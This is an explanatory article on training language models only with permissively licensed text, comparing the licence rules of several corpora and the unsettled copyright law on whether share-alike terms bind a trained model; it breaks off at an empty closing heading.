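# Permissively licensed pre-training data: what public-domain, CC0 and CC BY-only corpora leave out and what that costs

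## Copyright, licences and pre-training data

Permissively licensed pre-training data is text that a developer may use to train a language model without negotiating with anyone, either because no copyright covers it or because its owner has already given permission with few conditions. A few developers use only such text, mainly so that they can sell or share their models without copyright disputes. This rules out most of the text that other developers rely on. Most of the evidence on what is missing, and how much worse it makes the models, comes from three collections: the GPT-NL Public Corpus, made for a Dutch language model; the KL3M Data Project, by American legal scholars; and the Common Pile, by academic and open-source researchers. Each collection accepts a different set of licences, so each leaves out different text.

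### Pre-training and the web

Pre-training is the stage at which a language model acquires most of its knowledge. The developer gathers a very large body of text, called a pre-training corpus, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Common Pile v0.1* that a model learns the structure of language and a broad base of knowledge about the world in this way.

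The corpus therefore limits the model. If it contains almost no medicine, or nothing from the last ten years, the model will be weak there unless the developer fills the gap later. The range of subjects, kinds of writing, languages and dates in a corpus is its coverage, which a developer risks reducing by discarding text.

Developers also want a great deal of text, and modern corpora contain trillions of tokens. One trillion tokens is equivalent to more than seven million novels, at roughly 130,000 tokens each. Most developers have turned to the public web to find that much writing. Many early language models drew on Common Crawl, a huge and regularly updated copy of web pages. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) reports that Common Crawl and the later training sets C4, the Pile and Dolma all contain extensive copyrighted material. It also notes that computational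 linguists in the earlier days of the internet hesitated to include web pages in their corpora because they worried about copyright.

Those linguists had a point, because copyright covers much more than books and films. It typically protects any original, creative work fixed in a lasting form, including product reviews, forum posts and newspaper articles. It also gives the owner control over copying, and training involves a lot of copying. In an article on a pending European case, Verfassungsblog (2025) describes how a developer copies content into a data set, formats it, and processes it again during training and testing. Each of these steps needs either a licence from the owner or a legal exception. Here, "unlicensed text" means text that a developer uses without a licence, whether or not an exception covers it.

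Kandpal and colleagues describe numerous lawsuits by copyright owners, with possible damages in the billions of dollars, and a sharp rise from mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI crawlers. They also cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote pre-training text, even at low wage rates, would cost billions. Open research projects have an additional problem because they want to publish the corpus along with the model, which makes the copying visible. Takedown notices under US copyright law have already targeted the Pile.

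### Works that nobody owns

Text in the public domain is the safest for a developer to use because it has no copyright. A work is in the public domain if its copyright has expired, if it was never protected, or if its author chose to give up the copyright.

The familiar way for a work to enter the public domain is for its copyright to expire. Emory University's *Works from 1930 enter the US public domain* (2026) records that thousands of works from 1930, including William Faulkner's novel *As I Lay Dying*, became free for everyone in the United States on 1 January 2026. Copyright takes a long time to expire (nearly a century in this case), so books that enter the public domain this way are old.

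The largest group of works that never have copyright is the writings of the US federal government. Under section 105 of the US Copyright Act, anything that a federal officer or employee prepares as part of official duties, such as a new agency regulation, is in the public domain in the United States from the moment it exists. Authors Alliance's *The World’s Most Prolific Public Domain Publisher (Sec. 105)* (2026) sets out the limits of this rule. The government can still hold copyrights that somebody else transfers to it, and since 2019 the Secretary of Defense has been able to exempt the faculty of military academies. A government document may also quote from a book that is still in copyright, and the quotation remains under copyright. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that their own corpus may contain some material of this sort.

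Finally, an author can give up copyright in a work, usually by using CC0, which comes from Creative Commons, a nonprofit organisation that writes standard copyright licences for anyone to use. Some countries do not let authors give up copyright, so CC0 has three layers. The author waives all rights; if the waiver fails, a fallback licence lets anyone do anything with the work; and if that fails too, the author has promised not to assert copyright in a way that defeats the waiver's purpose. On arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, every abstract is under CC0, but the author of each paper chooses the licence for the full text. Kandpal and colleagues could therefore include the abstracts of all the papers, over 2.4 million, but the full text of only those with an open licence.

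CC0 does not clear everything. Trademarks and patents may still apply, as may the privacy rights of people who appear in the work.

### The four Creative Commons conditions

Creative Commons offers six licences, built from four conditions, for authors who want to share their work without giving up their copyright. *3.3 License Types*, a unit of the Creative Commons training course, explains each licence.

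BY stands for attribution, which means whoever uses the work must credit its creator. All six licences include this condition, even CC BY, the least restrictive. A developer who republishes a corpus can meet it fairly easily by keeping the authors' names with the documents. Crediting the right author when a model produces a sentence is much harder, because nobody can yet reliably trace an output back to the texts that shaped it. Kandpal and colleagues treat this as an open research problem, and Bommarito and colleagues go further and call it difficult and expensive, if not impossible.

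The NC (non-commercial) condition prohibits uses aimed mainly at commercial advantage or payment. It applies to the use regardless of who the user is, so a company may use an NC work for non-commercial purposes, and a charity that sells copies of it at a profit breaks the licence.

The ND (no derivatives) term prohibits people from sharing adapted versions of a work. Translations and film versions of novels are adaptations, but spelling corrections and conversions to another file format are not. People may still adapt ND works in private, and in Creative Commons' view, organisations can mine them for data without violating the term. These permissions help researchers more than companies that want to release a model.

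The share-alike (SA) condition permits adaptations, but anyone who shares one must put it under the same licence or one of a few compatible licences. Adaptations that are never shared do not trigger the condition. Collecting several works side by side, as in an anthology, does not adapt any of them. It is less clear whether a language model trained on such a collection is an adaptation of the works in it.

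No licence combines ND and SA, because ND prohibits the sharing that SA regulates. This is why there are six licences and not eight. The table compares these six and CC0.

| Instrument | Commercial use? | Sharing adapted versions? | Other terms for the adapted version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CC BY | Yes | Yes | Yes, with credit to the author |
| CC BY-SA | Yes | Yes | No, same or compatible licence only |
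| CC BY-NC | No | Yes, non-commercially | Yes, but the original stays non-commercial |
| CC BY-NC-SA | No | Yes, non-commercially | No, same or compatible licence only |
| CC BY-ND | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| CC BY-NC-ND | No | No | Does not arise |

CC BY-SA, the licence Wikipedia requires for contributed text, allows commercial use, although people often assume that a company cannot use text under it. A publisher may, for example, print a hundred Wikipedia articles as a book and sell it for twenty euros, as long as the book credits the authors and respects the licence. The publisher may also translate the articles into Dutch and sell the translation. But the translation is an adaptation, so the publisher must release it under CC BY-SA or a compatible licence, and any buyer may then copy it and sell it again.

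Wikipedia's licence allows commercial use, but a developer who wants to sell a model may still exclude Wikipedia because the share-alike condition might also apply to a model trained on its text. Bommarito and colleagues gave a reason of this kind when they left Wikipedia out of KL3M.

### Permissive and openly licensed

CC BY is both an open and a permissive licence, while CC BY-SA is open but not permissive, though people tend to use the two words interchangeably. Text is openly licensed if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Kandpal and colleagues adapt this definition from the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition. CC BY and CC BY-SA both meet it. Licences with an NC or ND condition do not, because NC restricts commercial use and ND restricts sharing modified versions.

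"Permissive" is a narrower category than "open". A permissive licence lets people release adapted versions under terms they choose, usually as long as they give credit. CC BY is permissive, but CC BY-SA is not. A permissive-only corpus can therefore include public-domain, CC0 and CC BY text, but nothing with a share-alike, non-commercial or no-derivatives condition. This excludes a good deal of open text, of which English Wikipedia is the best-known example.

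Programmers have worked with this division for decades. The MIT, BSD and Apache licences are permissive, so a company may build code under them into a closed commercial product if it keeps the required notices. Under the GNU General Public License, or GPL, a company may sell a program that contains GPL code, but when it distributes the program it must pass on the source code and the same freedoms to whoever receives it. Programmers call this copyleft. Creative Commons modelled its share-alike condition on the GPL, according to its *About The Licenses*.

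Writing about AI uses "permissive" more loosely than the software definition does. Common Corpus, another large training set, was described by its makers as containing only data that is "uncopyrighted or permissively licensed". Yet Kandpal and colleagues list CC BY-SA among the licences it accepts, and the software definition does not count share-alike licences as permissive. A buyer who wants to avoid share-alike terms therefore has to check the list of licences.

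An open licence does not show whether an author would welcome the use of their work as training data. Someone who put a blog under CC BY in 2010 was probably not thinking of language models. Kandpal and colleagues concede this, but point out that most open licences grant their rights in all media and formats, including those not yet invented. That is a fairly good legal answer but a weaker one on consent, and they call their corpus a first step towards ethical data collection.

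### How other developers train without a licence

Most developers do not filter by licence. They rely on exceptions to copyright, mainly fair use in the United States and the text and data mining exception in the European Union.

Fair use is a doctrine of US law that permits some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's permission. Courts decide case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. The U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* warns that no set number of words or pages is guaranteed to be safe.

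The case-by-case approach has so far produced mixed results for AI training. According to Hollich's *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a June 2025 decision about books, found training to be fair use. The judge considered Anthropic's storage of pirated copies separately. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that this ruling, and one in *Kadrey v. Meta* the same month, rested on the facts before each court.

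On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court reached the opposite result in a different kind of dispute. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. The judicial opinions on Westlaw are in the public domain, but Westlaw's editors write short summaries of the legal points, called headnotes, and ROSS's contractor used thousands of these to prepare training material. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the court that the headnotes were protected by copyright and that the use was not fair. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The case is a poor guide to language models, because ROSS was a direct competitor and its system only returned passages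 from existing opinions, without generating new text. It may be more useful to people who collect public-domain text, because it shows how easily public-domain documents can come with copyrighted notes.

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive creates an exception for text and data mining. It allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for automated analysis, including commercial analysis. The exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. The amount of text available under the rule therefore depends on how many rights holders opt out.

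Lawyers disagree over whether "mining" includes training generative models, and the question is now before the EU's highest court in *Like Company v Google*. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, said that the exception does, as a rule, cover such training. His advice does not bind the court, which has yet to rule, according to the press notice *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The court may not decide this point. Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the Hungarian publisher's articles, and he advised the judges to declare them inadmissible. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) also warns at the start that some of his answers on such matters are provisional.

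Contracts may also restrict a developer who relies on these exceptions. Many websites' terms of use prohibit scraping or AI training, and Bommarito and colleagues argue that an owner might sue for breach of those terms even where copyright law permits the copying. They note that courts and scholars disagree about this.

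## How developers decide which licences to admit

A developer who would rather not depend on fair use or the text and data mining exception needs a rule for sorting documents by legal status. Four projects have published theirs in some detail. KL3M and the GPT-NL Public Corpus exclude share-alike text, while the Common Pile and MixtureVitae, a smaller corpus by an international group of researchers, allow it.

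### Rules that refuse share-alike text

Bommarito and colleagues applied three tests, in a fixed order, to every candidate source for KL3M. They first check whether the text was free of copyright when it was written. US federal government writings pass, as do laws and court decisions, the latter two under a doctrine that dates to an 1834 Supreme Court case and that the court applied again in 2020. A source that passes normally enters the corpus without further checks. The same kind of document may fail if it comes from another country, such as the United Kingdom, where the Crown holds the copyright in many government works.

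If the text was originally under copyright, the developers check whether it has since entered the public domain. This is why KL3M contains the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* and not a recent one. Court documents that the Free Law Project released under CC0 also pass this check. US patents pass too, because the patent office treats their text and drawings as generally free of copyright restrictions.

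For KL3M, Bommarito and colleagues test the licence or terms of use of any text still in copyright. They check whether the terms allow commercial use and adaptations, impose share-alike, or prohibit scraping or AI training, and whether a developer can realistically give the required credit. The credit requirement makes them unusually strict with CC BY. They accept it where one acknowledgement can cover a whole collection, as with documents that the EU publishes on similar terms, but ten thousand CC BY blog posts by different people would probably fail. Text with a share-alike, non-commercial or no-derivatives condition always fails. Only three sources entered KL3M through this test: the EU's Official Journal, UK legislation, and company filings with the US securities regulator.

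Developers still use judgement when applying a rule this strict. Bommarito and colleagues warn that the UK's Open Government Licence restricts computational analysis in ways that would complicate training, yet they include UK legislation released under version 3.0 of the licence because they consider that version compatible with CC BY.

van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, arrive at a similar list by thinking about the finished model. The law has not settled whether a language model is an adaptation of the text it learned from, so they assume that it could be. If it is, a developer who trains on no-derivatives text and releases the model has shared a prohibited adaptation. A developer who trains on share-alike text has to release the model under the same terms, which may not suit a company that wants to sell it. Non-commercial text is out because the corpus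 has to be usable for commercial models. This leaves public-domain, CC0 and CC BY text. They accept CC BY as a class, without KL3M's extra check on whether giving credit is practical.

Software needs its own rule because there are so many software licences. Van Oort and colleagues accept Apache 2.0, MIT, BSD and the Unlicense, but not the GPL. They chose these four licences because they are common and their terms are the easiest to apply to training.

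Besides a suitable licence, Van Oort and colleagues want text that is useful for the model and does not contain a large amount of harmful or biased material. Where the law is unclear, they are cautious because they assume that the owners of much of this text never intended it for training.

### Rules that accept share-alike text

For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues follow the Open Definition, which allows share-alike licences such as Wikipedia's. For code, they accept licences approved by the Blue Oak Council, a group of lawyers that evaluates software licences. If a repository carries several licences, all of them must be open.

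Kandpal and colleagues accept a source only if they are confident that the copyright holder, and not a later uploader, supplied the licence. They also disregard licences on collections. FineWeb, a large web corpus, is released under an open licence called ODC-By, but that licence covers only the compilation. The individual pages still belong to whoever wrote them, so a developer who relied on the licence would be using millions of unlicensed pages.

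*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) sorts its sources by legal risk and ranks public-domain and openly licensed text lowest. It counts Wikipedia among its permissive websites, although Wikipedia's licence is share-alike. It ranks code from The Stack slightly higher. The Stack collects software repositories with a permissive licence file at the top level, but that licence may not cover everything inside, because programmers often copy in other people's code.

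Their remaining tier is government material. Besides US federal pages, Nguyen and colleagues include pages by other governments, which may be in copyright and carry no licence. For these they rely on fair use and the EU's exception, which the stricter projects try to avoid. They argue that governments publish such pages for the public to use, and that a free corpus is unlikely to harm a market that hardly exists. They drop pages with phrases such as "All Rights Reserved". The remaining pages make up about 11 billion of the corpus's 211 billion tokens, or roughly 5%, so a buyer who needs a licence for every document could not use MixtureVitae as it stands. Nguyen and colleagues say that they cannot guarantee the absence of legal risk and advise users to consult a lawyer.

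Developers also find some web pages by searching for phrases such as "CC-BY-SA". This is a weak test because the phrase may refer to a single photograph on the page. Kandpal et al. and van Oort et al. therefore checked the largest websites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered the text.

Developers also disagree about whether to admit text written by language models. Kandpal and colleagues avoid it because it is unclear whether anyone may put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. Van Oort and colleagues allow a model to translate or reword a permissible source, but not to write articles from its own knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues accept generated text if both the starting material and the model have permissive licences. But a model's licence covers only its files, and the developer may well have trained it on ordinary web pages.

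### Ten documents under four rules

The table applies each rule to ten documents, judged only on their legal status.

| Document | KL3M | GPT-NL | Common Pile | MixtureVitae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New US federal regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Law dictionary from 1910 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Essay under CC0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Textbook under CC BY | Only if credit is practical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
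| Wikipedia article (CC BY-SA) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blog under CC BY-NC | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Report under CC BY-ND | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Program under the MIT licence | Only if credit is practical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-US government page with no licence | No | No | No | Yes, as low-risk |
| Newspaper article, all rights reserved | No | No | No | No |

MixtureVitae's entries for non-commercial and no-derivatives text are unclear because Nguyen and colleagues do not directly say whether they accept these licences. In one place they describe the accepted licences as "CC-BY-*", which could cover nearly any Creative Commons licence. They also accept a small amount of text from CourtListener, a website of court decisions. They describe the site's terms as CC BY-ND but accept the text on the grounds that the decisions themselves are in the public domain.

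KL3M and GPT-NL are close in the table, but their difference over CC BY matters a great deal in practice. Open-access science, for instance, consists of papers by a great many authors, and Bommarito and colleagues consider it close to impossible to credit all of them whenever a model produces a sentence. Van Oort and colleagues admit a large collection of such papers.

### Unsettled law on training

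Developers would not need to decide which licences to admit if they knew that training needed no permission. In April 2025 Bommarito and colleagues expected the legal ambiguity to last for years, and the decisions since then have not removed it.

A developer can win a fair use ruling on training and still pay heavily for how it obtained the text. Nguyen and colleagues summarise *Bartz v. Anthropic* as finding that training on purchased copies of books was fair use, and they read *Kadrey v. Meta* as a second such finding. Anthropic nonetheless agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the lawsuit over its pirated copies, according to a 2025 BBC report that van Oort and colleagues cite.

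The trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the dispute over Westlaw's headnotes, found the question difficult and changed his mind during the case. He was Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily in the trial court. The ABA Journal reports that in February 2025 he held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. The appeals court upheld his decision and called the matter an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

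Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, treats the ruling as a bad sign for companies that train chatbots. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but judges in California, where *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were decided, remain free to disagree with it.

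In the European case, *Like Company v Google*, developers so far have only Advocate General Szpunar's opinion. He concludes that training involves copying, but that the exception for text and data mining generally covers it. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the exception requires lawful access, which rules out pirate sites, and that the court often follows such opinions.

Szpunar's advice on chatbot answers also affects developers with licensed corpora. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he thinks a chatbot provider may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot retrieves a news article and repeats its wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Reporting only the facts would not infringe. Van Oort and colleagues expect people to use GPT-NL largely to interpret information from outside sources such as databases. A licensed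 training corpus would not protect a company that connected the model to newspaper websites and let it reproduce the articles.

### Contracts, opt-outs and buyers

Even after a favourable copyright ruling, a website's owner might sue a developer for breaking the site's terms of use. In the United States, the developer would reply that federal copyright law overrides the contract. Bommarito and colleagues report that most academics favour the developer's position, but they also cite a survey of 279 US cases in which the prevailing approach was to let contract claims go ahead. The risk has grown as large platforms, including Reddit and X, have rewritten their terms to deal with AI training.

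In Europe, the practical difficulty is finding the opt-outs. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should avoid, but EU law only requires an opt-out to be machine-readable, so an owner may put it elsewhere. Van Oort and colleagues know of no readily available crawler that can recognise every form of opt-out with an acceptable error rate. They therefore leave out most of Common Crawl and keep only pages with a permissive licence. Biga (2026) defends the opt-out system in *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, but agrees that it needs standard machine-readable notices to work.

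Developers also consider their customers. Bommarito and colleagues describe legal uncertainty as a risk for a model's users as well as its makers. The GPT-NL project needed text for a model that could be used commercially. A bank or a ministry would plausibly prefer a model with a clear legal history. But developers' views of what users need are weak evidence that customers would accept a worse model, or pay more, to get that clarity.

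Developers who publish their corpus have a more concrete reason to be strict. The KL3M and GPT-NL developers release their collections under CC BY so that others can train on them with little more than an acknowledgement. They could not offer Wikipedia articles on those terms, because the articles would have to keep their share-alike licence. A company that keeps its training data private avoids this problem, although it may still be sued.

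Some of the motivation is moral. Bommarito and colleagues object that developers have taken text, without permission or payment, from the people whose jobs the models are most likely to threaten. A developer who holds this view might use only licensed text even if courts ruled that training on unlicensed text was lawful.

### The case for using more text

Critics of strict filtering can reply that these projects are obeying conditions that do not apply to them. A copyright licence permits what the law would otherwise prohibit. If an exception already allows a developer to copy a text for training, the developer does not need the licence and so does not have to meet its conditions. The Creative Commons 4.0 licences expressly do not apply to uses covered by an exception or limitation, including fair use.

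On this view, a European company could train on Wikipedia under the text and data mining exception, without relying on the share-alike licence. It could do the same with a blog under a non-commercial licence if it had lawful access and the author had not opted out. KL3M and GPT-NL would then be excluding Wikipedia and a large part of the web when they could legally use both.

By their own terms, Creative Commons licences do not apply where the use is fair use. This also weakens the suggestion by Bommarito and colleagues that a developer who ignores Wikipedia's share-alike condition is arguably in breach of contract even if the training is fair use. The argument is stronger against a website whose terms of use expressly forbid AI training and make no exception for fair use.

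Biga adds that authors keep some protection when training is free. Copyright still applies to a model's output, so authors can object if it reproduces their work nearly word for word. In Biga's view, the training stage may not be the most effective place to protect authors. This will not satisfy authors who object that a model competes with them without copying any particular passage.

The exceptions do not cover everything the strict projects do, however. The EU exception allows reproductions for text and data mining, but it does not allow a developer to distribute the copies to the public, as KL3M, GPT-NL and the Common Pile do. They need licences for that whatever the courts decide about training. With fair use, a developer usually learns whether it applies only after somebody has sued. The rules also vary between countries. Bommarito and colleagues cite a count of more than forty countries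 with some form of fair use or fair dealing, home to over a third of the world's population, but a defence that succeeds in one of them may fail in another.

The objection is therefore strongest against a European developer who keeps the corpus private and can reliably honour opt-outs. If the Court of Justice adopts Szpunar's reading, that developer will have little reason in copyright law to exclude Wikipedia from the training data, unless the finished model counts as a copy or an adaptation of the text.

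## Whether share-alike terms bind a trained model

KL3M and GPT-NL leave out Wikipedia because a model trained on it might have to carry the same licence, CC BY-SA. That depends on how a few clauses of the licence apply to a model, and on how much of its training text the model still contains.

### The clauses of CC BY-SA

Version 4.0 of the licence applies share-alike to "Adapted Material", which Creative Commons defines as material "derived from or based upon the Licensed Material". The new material must itself be protected by copyright or a similar right, and the original must have been translated, rearranged, transformed or otherwise changed in a way that needs the owner's permission.

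Creative Commons' *ShareAlike interpretation* quotes the condition, which applies "if You Share Adapted Material You produce". The condition requires the same or a compatible licence and prohibits "any additional or different terms or conditions" that restrict the rights under that licence, as well as technical locks that would have the same effect. Under the licence, sharing means providing material to the public by a method that needs copyright permission.

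Under another clause, "this Public License does not apply" where an exception such as fair use covers what somebody does with the work.

### The argument for leaving Wikipedia out

The case for excluding share-alike text has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer needs the licence in order to train on Wikipedia.
2. The trained model is an adaptation of Wikipedia.
3. A developer who releases or sells the model shares it with the public.
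4. The developer must therefore put the model under CC BY-SA or a compatible licence.

Van Oort and colleagues reason roughly this way. Bommarito and colleagues are more definite and write that share-alike would force developers to release their models under identical terms.

Share-alike terms bind a trained model only if all three premises are true, and each is in doubt. In *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences*, Szkalej and Senftleben, copyright scholars at the University of Amsterdam, identify three main difficulties in applying share-alike to machine learning: establishing which training steps are uses that copyright covers, working out how licence conditions interact with exceptions, and finding protected traces of the original works after training.

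A cautious developer may still exclude Wikipedia in case a court rules that share-alike terms bind a trained model. But the size of that risk matters, because excluding Wikipedia removes an entire encyclopedia from the training data.

### Whether training needs the licence

If a copyright exception covers everything a developer does, the first premise of the argument for exclusion is false. Creative Commons believes that copyright often permits training and that its licence conditions therefore have "limited application to machine reuse".

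In its September 2026 *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, Creative Commons still recommends that authors choose the most flexible licence that suits their goals. A stricter licence may stop a teacher from translating a text without stopping an AI company from training on it.

In a primer on AI training, Creative Commons separately advises developers who want to minimise risk to act as if every licence condition applied: leave out no-derivatives text, train on non-commercial text only for non-commercial purposes, and release models based on share-alike text under the same licence. This is very close to GPT-NL's rule. Creative Commons warns, however, that following this advice will probably mean doing more than copyright law or the licences require.

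A German court has taken a narrower view of the EU exception for text and data mining. It accepted that the exception covers copying to prepare training data, but not training the model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). Advocate General Szpunar has since read the exception more broadly, and the Court of Justice has yet to rule. The Munich court based its reasoning on its finding that the model had stored some of the works, which is also relevant to whether a model can be an adaptation.

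### Whether a model contains its training text

The case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". GEMA manages rights for songwriters and music publishers. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were. ChatGPT answered without searching the web and gave slightly or heavily altered versions of the lyrics. All nine had been in OpenAI's training data, according to LG München I's published judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

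The court compared the answers with the originals and concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics. PwC's *LG München* reports that the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. They also thought it irrelevant that a model stores only probability values. A lyric could be present in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, even if nobody could locate a separate block of data holding it. The court therefore treated the models as containing copies of the lyrics and ordered OpenAI to stop making such copies. The case is now pending at the higher regional court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

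In July 2026 the same chamber reached a similar conclusion about Suno, a music generator. The dispute was about the music of six songs, not their lyrics, and GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts per song to get the disputed outputs. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) describes how the judges distinguished a model that can reproduce a work from one that has only learned statistical patterns. That judgment is not final either. Since one chamber decided both cases, the second adds little evidence about how other judges would rule.

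The High Court in London took a different view of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. According to Hollich's summary, the court reasoned that the model is not an infringing copy because it does not store copies of the works. Getty has taken its case to the Court of Appeal (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

The German and English results are compatible up to a point, because a model may memorise some works and not others. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) calls memorisation generally uncommon. The Munich judgment contains a plausible explanation of when it happens: a model is more likely to reproduce a text that appeared many times in its training data, for instance because many websites posted it. This applies to popular lyrics and to well-known Wikipedia articles, which other websites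 copy freely. A model trained on Wikipedia has therefore probably memorised some passages, though nobody can say how many in general. Creative Commons points out that the usual check is to look for outputs that closely resemble the original, which reveals only the passages that somebody manages to extract.

### The difference between a copy and an adaptation

Van Oort and colleagues cite memorisation to support treating a model as a derivative work. Their evidence shows that a model can contain some of its training text, but it doesn't show that the model is an adaptation, which it must be for share-alike terms to apply.

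Suppose the only Wikipedia text a model can reproduce is the opening paragraph of the article on photosynthesis. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the model contains a copy of that paragraph. A printed anthology containing the same paragraph would not be an adaptation of it. Its publisher would have to credit the authors and leave the paragraph under CC BY-SA, but could license the rest of the book on any terms. If a model is like an anthology, memorising the paragraph would not bring the whole model under share-alike.

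But the comparison with an anthology is imperfect, because a publisher can cut a page out of a book, whereas the parameters that reproduce the paragraph on photosynthesis also help the model write about football. Creative Commons requires a translation to stay under share-alike because nobody can separate it from the original. A lawyer could say the same of a model and its memorised text. Van Oort and colleagues hint at this when they suggest that training transforms or translates text into the model's parameters. This is probably the best argument for their position, but it works only if the model has kept protected wording. Copyright does not cover the facts in an encyclopedia, so a model that had learned only those facts would not be an adaptation.

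The Munich court has not resolved whether share-alike terms bind a trained model. In the Suno case, it saw no need to distinguish reproduction from adaptation, because any adaptation in a fixed form is also a reproduction. The court could decide whether Suno had infringed copyright without doing so, but the distinction matters under CC BY-SA, which permits both and attaches share-alike only to adaptations.

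By definition, Adapted Material must also be protected by copyright or a similar right, and it is unclear whether a model's weights are. A computer calculates them, and Hollich notes that the US Copyright Office looks for human authorship when it assesses works made with AI. If weights have no such protection, the share-alike condition does not apply to them. A company would hesitate to use this defence, however, because it would be conceding that it does not own a copyright in the model it sells.

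### Models that stay on the developer's server

A company that posts its model's weights for anyone to download provides the model to the public. With most commercial chatbots, the weights stay on the company's servers and customers receive only answers. The natural reading of the licence is that the company shares the answers but not the model. It would owe credit and share-alike terms for an answer that closely reproduced or adapted a Wikipedia passage, but it would not have to license the model to anyone.

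The Munich rulings do not contradict this, because neither OpenAI nor Suno had GEMA's permission to copy the songs. The court objected to copies inside the model as well as to those in the answers, and Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* reads the Suno judgment as treating a model on German servers as an infringement in itself. But CC BY-SA gives everyone permission to copy, and adds the share-alike condition only when an adaptation reaches the public. A company whose private model had memorised Wikipedia would therefore be in a much better position than OpenAI was with Grönemeyer's lyrics.

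A court could still decide that customers have access to a model when they send it questions. The licence's definition of sharing includes letting people reach material at a place and time of their choice, which is close to a test that the Munich court applied to Suno. GEMA's claim failed that test because the judges were not satisfied that the public could obtain the songs whenever it wanted, since some outputs had taken up to 176 identical prompts. GEMA won on a broader right of public communication, and that finding concerned the outputs. But PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court also ordered Suno to stop offering the model in Germany. The status of a hosted model is therefore less certain than the wording of CC BY-SA alone suggests.

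A private sale is also a borderline case. A developer who installs a model at one bank under a confidential contract is no longer using it only internally, but giving a copy to one paying customer may not count as providing it to the public.

If share-alike doesn't bind hosted models, it mostly affects developers who publish their weights. This is odd, because Creative Commons designed the condition to keep adaptations available to everyone.

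### The conflict with exclusive licensing

Even if share-alike terms bind a trained model, a company may sell the model under CC BY-SA. It could charge a hospital €50,000 for a copy and earn more from hosting or technical support, but it could not stop the hospital from posting the model online for anyone to use, including the company's competitors. The terms therefore conflict with business models in which the seller controls copying.

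Van Oort and colleagues call share-alike terms potentially undesirable for a commercial model, which is fair. Bommarito and colleagues say such terms conflict irreconcilably with commercial licensing. That is accurate for a licence that forbids the buyer to pass the model on, but too strong as a claim about commerce in general.

Developers who give their models away would also have difficulties. Licences for free models may prohibit certain uses, such as surveillance, but CC BY-SA does not allow developers to add such restrictions. They could not choose Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, because Creative Commons has not named it as compatible with CC BY-SA.

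If a model were an adaptation of its training text, a developer who trained on both CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC-SA text could not release the model under any licence, because the first requires terms that allow commercial use and the second requires terms that prohibit it. This does not prove that a model is not an adaptation, since the same conflict arises when someone combines two textbooks with incompatible licences. But it would affect any developer who had trained on a broad sample of the web, and a court might be reluctant to accept a theory with that result.

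A developer who breaks a share-alike condition loses the licence and may then be liable for infringement, like anyone else who uses a work without permission. The model does not automatically become free for everyone to use. The developer can comply, settle with the copyright owners, or withdraw the model and train another without the text. Retraining may cost millions, so a developer has good reason to decide before training starts whether to include share-alike text such as Wikipedia.

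### The Wikimedia Foundation's reply

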